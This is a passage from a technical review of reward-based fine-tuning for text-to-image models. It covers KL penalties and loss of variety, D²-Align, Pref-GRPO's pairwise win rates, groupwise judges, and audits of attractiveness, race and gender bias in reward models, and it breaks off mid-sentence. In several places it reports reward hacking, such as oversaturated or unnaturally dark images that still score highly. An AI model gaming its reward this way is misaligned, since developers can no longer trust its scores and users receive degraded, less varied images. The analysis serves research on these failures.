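The forward KL averages over images from the reference model instead. It becomes infinite if the trained model completely drops something that the reference model can draw, so it might seem the natural choice for preserving variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum under this penalty:

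$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}{\lambda-r(c,x)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the two styles, starting from equal shares.

| β | Glossy share, reverse KL | Glossy share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 91% |
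| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99% |

The forward KL slows the collapse but does not prevent it. At β = 0.01 it keeps about 9 per cent of the images plain, compared with less than 1 per cent under the reverse KL. If the penalty is weak enough, one style still dominates.

GX-Chen and colleagues explain that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward changes the target itself, and the new target can be just as narrow. The usual intuition applies to a different procedure, fitting a model to a varied target by minimising the forward KL, which does tend to cover the whole target.

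*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares reward training under a KL penalty with a direct forward-KL fit to the target distribution. Its experiments use tiny language models that choose each symbol based on the previous one, with a reward for valid outputs. Reward training with the penalty drove validity towards 100 per cent and variety towards zero. The forward-KL fit stayed much closer to the target distribution, but only 43 per cent of its outputs were valid, so better coverage can mean keeping many invalid outputs.

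Results from larger language models are also mixed. ARMOR tracked both divergences during training with the reverse KL penalty. Raising β quickly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, which suggests that the model did not recover the kinds of answer it had dropped. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several penalties in a controlled task with many correct solutions. Its own method, CoKL, preserved more of those solutions than the forward or reverse KL at a similar level of correctness. But CoKL relies on a clear distinction between correct and incorrect answers, which doesn't exist for a prompt such as a request for a watercolour.

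Other proposals change how the reward enters the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Two outputs $a$ and $b$ are equally probable at the optimum when

$$r_a+\beta\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)=r_b+\beta\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)$$

Their method, MARA, adjusts the rewards of good outputs until this equation holds. It increased variety in language models and in models that design molecules, with no loss of quality. For images, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is intractable, so MARA would need a proxy for it.

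The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. The plain style would then keep $0.31/(0.31+0.36)$, or 46 per cent of the images. This share depends on where the reward scale has its zero, and a score learned from pairwise choices has no natural zero. Adding 1 to both rewards, for example, would make the split almost even.

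### Adding a second reward

Xue and colleagues counter the oily look by adding a CLIP score. They normalise the two rewards separately within each group and add the resulting advantages, so neither reward dominates just because its scale is larger. On FLUX.1-dev, this raised GenEval to 0.687, above the untrained model's 0.659. The HPS score still rose from 0.304 to 0.343, though not to the 0.372 it reached when it was the only reward.

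Training with both rewards was less successful in the rerun by Chen and colleagues, where DanceGRPO reached a GenEval score of only 0.581. Its CLIP score was 0.286, lower than the 0.293 it had reached without CLIP in the reward. In the original paper, adding CLIP raised the CLIP score from 0.376 to 0.427. The drop in the rerun suggests that its settings did not suit the combination, so its DanceGRPO results may understate what a well-tuned mixture can do.

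Flow-GRPO benefited more clearly. Adding CLIP tripled its style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133, though this was still below the untrained model's 0.179.

A second reward helps to the extent that it ranks images differently from the first. If CLIP scored the plain rendering 0.02 higher than the glossy one, the combined gap in the two-style example would shrink from 0.05 to 0.03. At β = 0.01, the glossy share would still be 95 per cent.

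### Correcting the direction of the reward: D²-Align

Chen and colleagues propose correcting the bias inside the reward model. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowered the reward of an overly glossy image. HPS v2.1 turns the prompt and the image into vectors and compares their directions, so adding a word to the prompt shifts the text vector. Their method, D²-Align, learns such a shift instead of relying on a hand-picked word.

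The first stage keeps FLUX.1-dev fixed and learns a single vector $b$ that applies to all prompts. For a text vector $e$, it forms $e_+$ from $e+b$ and $e_-$ from $e-b$, both scaled to length 1, and combines them:

$$\tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad \omega=1.5$$

The first stage trains $b$ for 3,000 steps on images from the fixed model to make their scores against $\tilde e$ as high as possible. The second stage fixes $b$ and trains FLUX.1-dev for 20 steps to raise the new score, using backpropagation as ReFL and DRaFT do. To get a clear image from any noise level, it adds known noise to a generated image and uses the same noise to reconstruct the image.

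If $b$ is short enough to ignore the rescaling, $\tilde e$ is $e+2b$, and the new score is the old one plus a bonus for images whose embeddings point in the direction of $b$. The first stage chooses $b$ to maximise the score of images from the untrained model, so the bonus probably rewards features that those images share. If so, D²-Align works partly as an anchor to the original FLUX.1-dev, somewhat like a KL penalty but measured in the reward model's features. Chen and colleagues describe it as suppressing inflated scores, which is compatible with this explanation because images that drift towards the glossy style would lose the bonus.

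The table compares D²-Align with SRPO, a recent method that also trained for 20 steps. In the last row, DanceGRPO uses the corrected score with no other change to its training.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout dispersion | Photographic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
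| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the learned vector | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

D²-Align raised the HPS score about 60 per cent as much as Flow-GRPO did, and its images were at least as varied as the untrained model's on all four measures. In a separate study, 20 evaluators compared images from five models for 100 prompts and chose D²-Align as the best overall 48.2 per cent of the time.

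Weaker optimisation of HPS does not seem to explain D²-Align's higher style coverage. Flow-GRPO with the CLIP reward reached the same HPS score (0.343) and the same GenEval score, but its style coverage was 0.133, compared with 0.253 for D²-Align. The comparison is imperfect because the training algorithms and the number of steps also differ. Short training may account for part of the result, since SRPO also increased style coverage in 20 steps without the learned vector.

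The DanceGRPO experiment isolates the vector's effect better because the training algorithm stays the same. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and photographic variance from 0.259 to 0.437. However, nearly all of the HPS gain disappeared, and the final score of 0.319 was barely above the untrained model's 0.310. A model trained with ordinary DanceGRPO and stopped early at 0.319 might also have kept much of its variety, but Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

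D²-Align's developers also designed DivGenBench, retrained the competing methods and ran both user studies, so the method's lead rests on their own evaluation. The evidence for the collapse itself is stronger, because the developers of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO had reported signs of it in their own models. An independent test of D²-Align would ideally tune every method for the same reward, compare the models at equal scores, and measure both how much images vary for one prompt and how well they follow many prompts.

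Even after a successful correction, the objective still amplifies any remaining difference in score. If the learned vector reduced the glossy style's lead from 0.05 to 0.01, a model at the optimum with β at 0.01 would still produce that style 73 per cent of the time. The corrected score also does not penalise near-copies, whereas DRIFT and some other methods reward variety directly.

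## Scoring images singly, in pairs or as a group: Pref-GRPO and Qwen-Image-PE

GRPO needs a reward for every image in a group. Usually a judge scores each image alone, but it can also compare the images two at a time or score them all together. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) switched to comparing pairs, and *Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switched to scoring the whole group together. Both report better results than with single scores. However, *Pref-GRPO* also changed the judge, and *Qwen-Image-PE* trained a model that rewrites prompts, not one that generates images.

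### The illusory advantage

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and saw two kinds of reward hacking. With HPS v2 as the reward, the score kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language reward model, the images gradually took on an unnaturally dark style.

They blame the way GRPO normalises rewards. Images from the same prompt often look alike, so a reward model gives them nearly the same score, and the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is very small. If $\Delta r_i$ is the difference between an image's reward and the group's mean, and we leave out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient is

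$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_t^i\,\Delta r_i\big)\Big]$$

A tiny gap between scores can therefore become a large advantage. Wang and colleagues call this the illusory advantage.

Pref-GRPO concludes from the formula that the gradient grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_r$, but this would be true only if the differences $\Delta r_i$ stayed the same as $\sigma_r$ shrank. They shrink together, as in the earlier example of rewards ten times closer together. In any group whose scores are not all equal, the average squared advantage is exactly 1. The problem is therefore that the training signal stays equally strong as images become more alike, instead of getting weaker.

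This matters most when scores contain random errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, it accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, but 80 per cent in a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.005. Normalisation gives both groups equal weight. Without it, the advantages in the second group would have an eighth of the variance of those in the first.

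One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the same work on language models, this improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry model. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward was an exact check of whether the answer was right. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantages would only make the updates smaller and would not stop the model from optimizing for unreliable scores. This objection is reasonable, but their experiments do not include a run without the division.

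### From scores to win rates

Pref-GRPO asks a judge which of two images is better, for every pair in the group. The reward of image $i$ is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb 1\,(x_i\succ x_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ and 0 otherwise. An image that beats five of the other seven has a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then normalises the win rates like any other reward.

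Wang and colleagues expect three benefits from using win rates. Win rates range from 0 to 1, so they vary more than clustered scores. They depend on how the images rank rather than on small fluctuations in the scores. Comparing pairs also resembles the way people judge similar pictures, since people usually find it easier to choose between two than to give each a consistent mark.

The experiment trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. As in DanceGRPO, all eight started from the same noise, which probably made close decisions common. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that reasons before giving a verdict.

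To test the results, Wang and colleagues built UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts that covers ten abilities, such as rendering text, arranging objects and drawing what a prompt logically implies. Each prompt has one to five specific requirements. They use Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image meets each requirement, and base the score on the share that are met. In a sample of 400 checks, its results matched the majority view of five human annotators 83 per cent of the time. The same automated procedure generated the training and test prompts, but no training prompt appears in the test.

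| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
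| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

A model trained with Pref-GRPO scored 5.84 percentage points higher on UniGenBench than one trained on UnifiedReward scores. The largest gains were in text, from 34.44 to 47.13, and logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. The lead was smaller on tests with prompts from other sources, at 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench, which tests how well a model combines objects and attributes.

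Pref-GRPO also had the highest image-quality scores, including on three measures that no run used in training. But these three are a weak check on reward hacking, because the model trained on HPS v2, whose images Wang and colleagues describe as oversaturated, scored higher on all of them than the original FLUX.1-dev. The sample images are better evidence that Pref-GRPO avoided the visible faults, but they are only examples.

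### How much came from the new judge

The comparison of Pref-GRPO with UnifiedReward changes both the scoring format and the judge. The baseline uses single-image scores from UnifiedReward, while Pref-GRPO uses pairwise verdicts from UnifiedReward-Think. A judge that reasons about the prompt could plausibly give better feedback on text and logic whether it scores images singly or in pairs.

In a control run (fifth row of the table), Wang and colleagues still used UnifiedReward scores, but only to decide which image in each pair was better, and then trained on the resulting win rates. This raised the UniGenBench score from 63.62 to 64.32, which accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain. The other 5.14 points came with the new judge. Even the 0.70 is uncertain, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained FLUX.1-dev, 61.30 and 60.97, depending on the comparison.

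Wang and colleagues report that the control also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, and they conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that win rates may have made training more stable but the judge accounts for most of the improvement in following prompts. Having UnifiedReward-Think score images singly would separate the two effects further, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

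The control ranked the images in exactly the same order as the original scores, so it cannot have worked by making comparisons more reliable. More likely, it worked because win rates limit the influence of images with unusual scores. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the other seven can have an advantage of up to 2.65. Converting the same scores to win rates reduces the best image's advantage to 1.53.

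### Testing the remedy with four images

Suppose a judge ranks four images consistently and without ties. The best image wins all three of its comparisons, the next wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none, so the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.373. The advantages are therefore +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however close the images are in quality.

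The table compares these advantages with the ones that GRPO would calculate directly from scores.

| Scores of the four images | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 3.300, 3.301, 3.302, 3.303 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 3.10, 3.11, 3.12, 3.50 | −0.64, −0.58, −0.52, +1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

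Using win rates changes nothing in the first two rows. The larger spread that Wang and colleagues describe exists before normalisation, but dividing by the standard deviation removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the change of format never matters for a group of two, because normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

In the third row, one image scores much higher than three similar ones. Direct scoring makes that image more probable and the other three less probable by similar amounts. Win rates ignore the size of its lead and give the second-best image a positive advantage, although it scores barely higher than the worst. This usefully limits the damage if the score of 3.50 was an error, but it discards the most important information in the group if the score was correct.

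The remedy therefore depends on how the judge decides between nearly equal images. If it picks at random, the win rates among four images still always differ, because there are six comparisons and six wins cannot be divided equally among four images. The same is true of eight images, which have 28 comparisons. So a judge that must always choose produces a full-strength update even when all the images are equally good.

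Random choices tend to cancel out over many groups. Wang and colleagues tested this by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10 per cent. On average, the reversals change a win rate of $w$ to $0.1+0.8w$, which compresses the differences but keeps the order. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But a consistent bias would not cancel out. If the judge always chose the slightly darker of two similar images, win rates would push the model towards darker images as steadily as a flawed score would.

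A consistent preference can also reduce variety. Suppose again that plain and glossy styles are equally common in the reference model, and that the judge always prefers a glossy image to a plain one but is split evenly between two images of the same style. Against a plain opponent, a glossy image wins 100 per cent of the time and a plain one 50 per cent. Against a glossy opponent, the figures are 50 per cent and zero. The gap in expected win rate is therefore 0.5 whatever the mix of styles. With β at 0.1, and leaving aside GRPO's extra division by the standard deviation, the optimum makes 99.3 per cent of the images glossy. If the judge preferred the glossy image only 60 per cent of the time, the gap would be 0.1 and the share would be 73 per cent. The share depends on how consistently the judge prefers a style, not on how much better the style is. None of the measures in the Pref-GRPO experiments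 would detect this loss of variety.

Win rates also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one style always produces an image worth 5 points, while another produces one worth 6 points 60 per cent of the time and a ruined image worth nothing otherwise. The second style wins 60 per cent of comparisons but averages only 3.6 points. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that training on win rates can favour the option with the lower average when rewards are random. In its simulations, GRPO with normalised scores also chose the worse option in all 20 runs, and only the version without normalisation chose the better one. This suggests that dividing by the standard deviation deserves as much attention as the choice between scores and pairs.

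Allowing ties would address the problem more directly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) does this for written moral arguments, using a model in which the chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is

$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu\,e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of answer $i$, and a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. If two answers are equally strong and $\nu$ is 2, a win, a loss and a tie each have a probability of one third. The method then subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. If every comparison is a tie, the comparisons produce no training signal. The same approach could work for images, but Pref-GRPO records only wins and losses. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) has since adopted Pref-GRPO's win rates to train image and video models.

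### Order effects and the cost of pairs

Changing the order in which a judge sees two images should not change its verdict. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing three open vision-language models the same pairs in both orders. The pairs come from the MMRB2 benchmark, apparently from its image-editing part.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Pairs with contradictory verdicts |
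|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B's verdicts were slightly less consistent than coin flips, which would contradict each other on half the pairs. The smallest-margin cases may therefore not be its only problem. Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency because a contradictory pair always contains one right verdict and one wrong one, and scores 50 per cent. On the pairs where they did not contradict themselves, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3-VL-8B were both right about 71 per cent of the time, so the larger model's advantage came mainly from contradicting itself less often.

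These figures show how an order effect could enter Pref-GRPO, although Bai and colleagues did not test UnifiedReward-Think, so the figures don't measure how often it contradicts itself. Suppose a judge chooses the first image whenever two are nearly alike, and a program always shows the lower-numbered image first. In a group of eight similar images, image 1 would win every comparison and image 8 would lose every one. Their advantages would be +1.53 and −1.53, only because of the order in which they were shown.

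Judging every pair in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties would remove much of this effect but would double the number of calls to the judge. The three formats require the following numbers of calls.

| Images in group | One call per image | One call per pair | Both orders of each pair | One call for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 1 |
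| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 | 1 |

Comparing every pair of $G$ images takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of calls. A call that scores a whole group is larger than a pairwise call, however, since the judge must process eight images to score a group of eight.

Comparing images in pairs added a modest delay in Pref-GRPO because the judge handled many pairs in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured reward time with four groups per training step. With eight images per group, scoring images singly took 3 seconds per step and comparing them in pairs took 7. With sixteen images per group, the times were 5 and 22 seconds. Their request counts match one call per pair, which suggests that they did not judge each pair in both orders.

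### A judge that plans before it scores

Bai and colleagues use pairs of images to train the judge and scores for single images to train the image model. Their judge, the Thinking Reward Model, writes a checklist for the prompt and image, typically with 8 to 14 points. It answers each point with yes or no, summarises the results for prompt alignment, aesthetics and technical quality, and gives a score from 0 to 10. They built it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on about 48,000 examples of image generation and editing. A larger teacher model drafted the checklists and scores, and human experts reviewed or adjusted them.

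They then trained the judge on about 4,000 preference pairs. For each pair, it wrote eight separate evaluations of the preferred image and eight of the rejected one, without seeing the two images together. An evaluation $y$ of the preferred image, with score $s(y)$, earned a reward of

$$r(y)=\mathbb 1\,\big[s(y)-\mu^->m\big]$$

Here $\mu^-$ is the average score of the rejected image and $m$ is a margin, set to 0.05 on a normalised scale for image generation. If the rejected image averages 0.70, a score of 0.76 for the preferred image earns the reward and 0.74 does not. A score of 0.95 earns the same reward as 0.76. The rule for the rejected image is symmetric.

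A reward based on the Bradley–Terry formula keeps growing with the gap between the two images' scores. When Bai and colleagues tried it, the judge's scores for preferred images moved towards the top of the scale and those for rejected images towards the bottom, which destroyed the finer distinctions that single scores should provide. The fixed margin greatly reduced this effect.

On two benchmarks of generated images, the trained judge agreed with human preferences on 71.2 and 67.9 per cent of the pairs to which it gave different scores. It gave equal scores to 12.2 per cent of the pairs in the first benchmark and 20.7 per cent in the second. Counting each tie as half right lowers its accuracy to 68.4 and 63.9 per cent. Ties can still be useful in GRPO, because eight images with equal scores produce no update, whereas forcing a ranking of the eight produces a full one. But if seven images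 tie and one scores slightly higher, normalisation still turns that small difference into an advantage of 2.65.

When Bai and colleagues used the judge to train FLUX.1-dev in groups of 24, the GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.73, close to Pref-GRPO's gain of 7.6 points on the same benchmark. Single scores can therefore produce a similar gain when the judge is good. The comparison does not show which format is better, because the training settings and judges differ. The scores also need not cluster much more tightly as training continues. In an image-editing experiment, the spread of rewards within a group fell by only 14.9 per cent over 300 steps with the judge, compared with 50.5 per cent with EditScore-72B, a larger reward model.

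*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) also mentions using a single score to filter out images below a threshold, which a pairwise judge cannot do without a reference image. Similarly, the average win rate in a group is always one half, so it does not show whether the images as a whole are improving during training.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, though it varies the labels used to train the judge rather than how the judge scores images. The developers trained two reward models from the same vision-language architecture. One learned to predict human annotators' absolute scores, and the other learned from choices between pairs of images. Both then scored images one at a time. In a visual comparison, reinforcement learning with the first model produced images with better texture and fewer artefacts. The report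 attributes this to absolute scores recording how good an image is, not just which of two is better.

The annotation rules suggest another explanation. Annotators of the pairs had to consider agreement with the prompt first, then distorted structures, then texture, and aesthetic appeal last, so the more attractive image could lose because of a small mismatch with the prompt. A reward model trained on such choices would learn less about appearance even if the pairwise format were harmless.

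### One judgement for the whole group

A groupwise judge is a compromise between scoring images alone and comparing every pair. It can use the other images as a reference and needs only one call. Qwen-Image-PE applies this idea to prompt enhancement, in which a language model expands a short request into a detailed prompt for an image model. The image model, Qwen-Image-2.1, stays fixed.

The enhancer, a language model, first learned to turn a short user request into a detailed description of a well-designed image. To create the training data, developers collected or generated such images, paired each with a short request, and had a vision-language model describe the image in detail.

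Reinforcement learning came next. For each request, the enhancer writes several prompts, and the image model draws one picture from each, using the same random seed. A program arranges the pictures in a grid and shows it to the judge, which scores all of them on one aspect of design: lighting, composition, layout or detail. A separate call covers each aspect. To reduce order effects, the program shuffles the grid and repeats the process $K$ times, then averages the scores that each picture received:

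$$r_{i,d}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_{i,d}^{(k)}$$

Here $i$ is the picture and $d$ is the aspect. The total reward is a weighted sum of the four design scores and a score for agreement with the original request. GRPO normalises this total within the group and uses it to update the enhancer. A KL penalty keeps the enhancer close to the version trained on captions.

With $D$ aspects and $K$ shuffled grids, the method makes $DK$ calls per group. For eight pictures, four aspects and two grids, it makes 8 calls, while scoring each picture singly would take 32 and comparing all pairs would take 112. Zhang and colleagues left out a pairwise version because they considered the number of calls impractical at their scale.

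Qwen-Image-PE compares scoring images as a group with scoring them singly, using the same design criteria and the same starting model, an enhancer with 397 billion parameters. It tests both on Qwen-Image-Bench, which evaluates images with a separate model trained on expert ratings.

| Training of the enhancer | Quality | Aesthetics | Alignment | Real-world fidelity | Creative generation | Overall |
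|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 57.10 | 63.34 | 62.33 | 55.82 | 70.12 | 61.52 |
| Then single scores | 56.96 | 62.80 | 61.92 | 56.70 | 70.03 | 61.36 |
| Then groupwise scores | 57.95 | 64.50 | 62.63 | 55.57 | 70.89 | 62.17 |

Training the enhancer on groupwise scores raised its result by 0.65 points over the starting model, while training on single scores lowered it by 0.16, a gap of 0.81 points. Groupwise scoring had its largest advantage in aesthetics, at 1.70 points, but single scoring did better on real-world fidelity. The evaluator scores images one at a time, so its format does not obviously favour the groupwise judge.

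These gains are small. The image model scored 54.36 without an enhancer. Learning from captions added 7.16 points, and groupwise training added only 0.65 more. The published comparison has no error bars, so it is hard to know how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

Zhang and colleagues took pairs of pictures generated during training and asked annotators which had the better lighting, composition, layout or detail. The groupwise scores matched the annotators' choices 59.1 per cent of the time. The single scores matched them 50.9 per cent of the time, close to chance, which helps to explain why training on them brought no benefit. Ties may account for part of the gap, since judges that score images separately often give two similar pictures the same mark.

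A groupwise judge may do better partly because its standard is steadier. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested repeated judgements of the same answers to visual reasoning problems. The rewards had an average variance of 0.026 across repetitions when a model scored each answer separately, and 0.016 when it ranked the answers together. A judge can be slightly stricter in one call than in another, but when it judges all the answers in a single call, any change in strictness affects them all. However, the experiment used written answers rather than generated images, and steadier rewards are not necessarily more accurate.

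Qwen-Image-PE does not show whether the groupwise format would help to train an image model. The enhancer affects images only through the prompt, so it cannot cause the kind of damage that Wang and colleagues saw when they changed FLUX.1-dev itself. The image model keeps all its abilities, including the ability to draw styles that the enhancer never adds to a prompt. Users could still get less varied images if the enhancer added the same dramatic lighting to every short prompt.

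No published study of image generation appears to compare all three formats with the same judge. Such a study would use one vision-language model to score images singly, in pairs and as a group, and train the same image model on each kind of reward. It would need to compare the formats twice, once with equal training steps and once with equal computation for the judge. It should also include runs without division by the standard deviation, since that division causes the illusory advantage, which can affect every format.

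The study would also need to measure variety. The judge in Qwen-Image-PE receives all the pictures together, but its criteria concern the design of each one, so eight almost identical sunsets with beautiful light could all score highly.

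## Social bias in reward models: audits of 2025 and 2026

A judge's scores can depend on who is in the picture, whether it scores images singly, in pairs or as a group. If two portraits for the prompt "a doctor" are equally sharp and equally faithful to the prompt, but most raters choose the one with the younger face, there is a bias in that single comparison. A well-matched pair of images can expose this kind of bias, and better instructions or labels could reduce it. Population bias, such as when nine out of ten generated doctors are male, appears only across many images and can arise even if each choice was reasonable.

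Three audits from 2025 and 2026 follow such preferences from human raters to reward models and on to image and video generators.

### Attractive faces and human raters

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good image. The 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were photographs of real people. Some participants were told to rank by image fidelity and quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

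The main analysis used only the real photographs, which should all be equally realistic. Participants still tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so careful wording can reduce the bias but does not remove it. But participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high rank may have influenced the rating.

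Public leaderboards rank models using choices like these. Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate 10,000 contests between two imaginary image models that both started with a rating of 1500. One supplied less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness 34.1) and the other more attractive generated faces (67.9). The model with the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67 per cent of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), the model with the real faces finished 12 points ahead.

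A 124-point lead is large, given that FLUX.2-dev gained only 69 points on Arena from its full reward training. But the simulation used faces with an unusually wide gap in attractiveness, and every comparison was between faces. If faces decided one comparison in ten and two models were otherwise equal, the same advantage would produce a lead of about 12 points, which is within the margin of error on FLUX.2-dev's rating. Mannering and colleagues also present the result as a vulnerability, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard.

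In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used AI models to label the gender and ethnicity of people in two preference datasets, HPS v2 and Pick-a-Pic. They kept only images of 42 common actions, such as baking or driving. When one image in a pair showed a man and the other a woman, HPS v2 raters chose the man more often for 18 of the 26 actions with enough data. Pick-a-Pic raters chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. The evidence for Pick-a-Pic is weak. If each action were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur 48 per cent of the time for Pick-a-Pic and 8 per cent of the time for HPS v2.

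Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, who account for 43 per cent of the HPS v2 sample and 40 per cent of the Pick-a-Pic sample. These shares alone do not show a preference, because the image models that generated the pairs may have produced White people more often. A better test would compare their share among the chosen images with their share among the rejected ones.

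### Attractiveness in the reward models

Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models learn the raters' bias. They edited 100 face photographs with a network that can strengthen or weaken a single attribute, such as "young" or "wearing a hat". They changed each of 40 attributes by four amounts, which gave 16,000 images, and then measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

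| Model | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with a pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

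CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a network that scores an image's beauty without seeing the prompt, serve as controls because neither was trained on choices between generated images. CLIP is the more useful control because PickScore and HPS v2.1 were both fine-tuned from it. Their strong response to attractiveness therefore probably came from preference training.

The LAION predictor depends on human taste because it was trained on people's aesthetic scores. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced most of those scores to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They also found that, among the web images the predictor rated highest, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict and men or LGBTQ+ people less often.

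Of the five preference models, ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness. Its annotators were told to judge set criteria such as fidelity, whereas Pick-a-Pic asked users which image they personally preferred. This difference in instructions may explain the weaker link, which would be consistent with the effect of wording in the human study, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in its images, raters and training.

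Editing one attribute can change others or add visible flaws, so Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of these models whose training data included real images. The correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two photograph collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. On images that a recent FLUX.2 model generated from detailed descriptions of faces, the correlations ranged from 0.07 for MPS to 0.19 for PickScore. The bias is therefore much weaker in ordinary use than in the tests on edited faces, but training on a score can amplify even a weak preference.

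### Race, gender and occupation

A team from Princeton and Harvard ran a broader audit of reward models. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used three collections of matched images in which race or gender changes while the pose, setting and occupation stay roughly the same. They paired the images with prompts that name an occupation or describe a person, for example as honest, poor or threatening. For every reward model, collection and prompt, they fitted the regression

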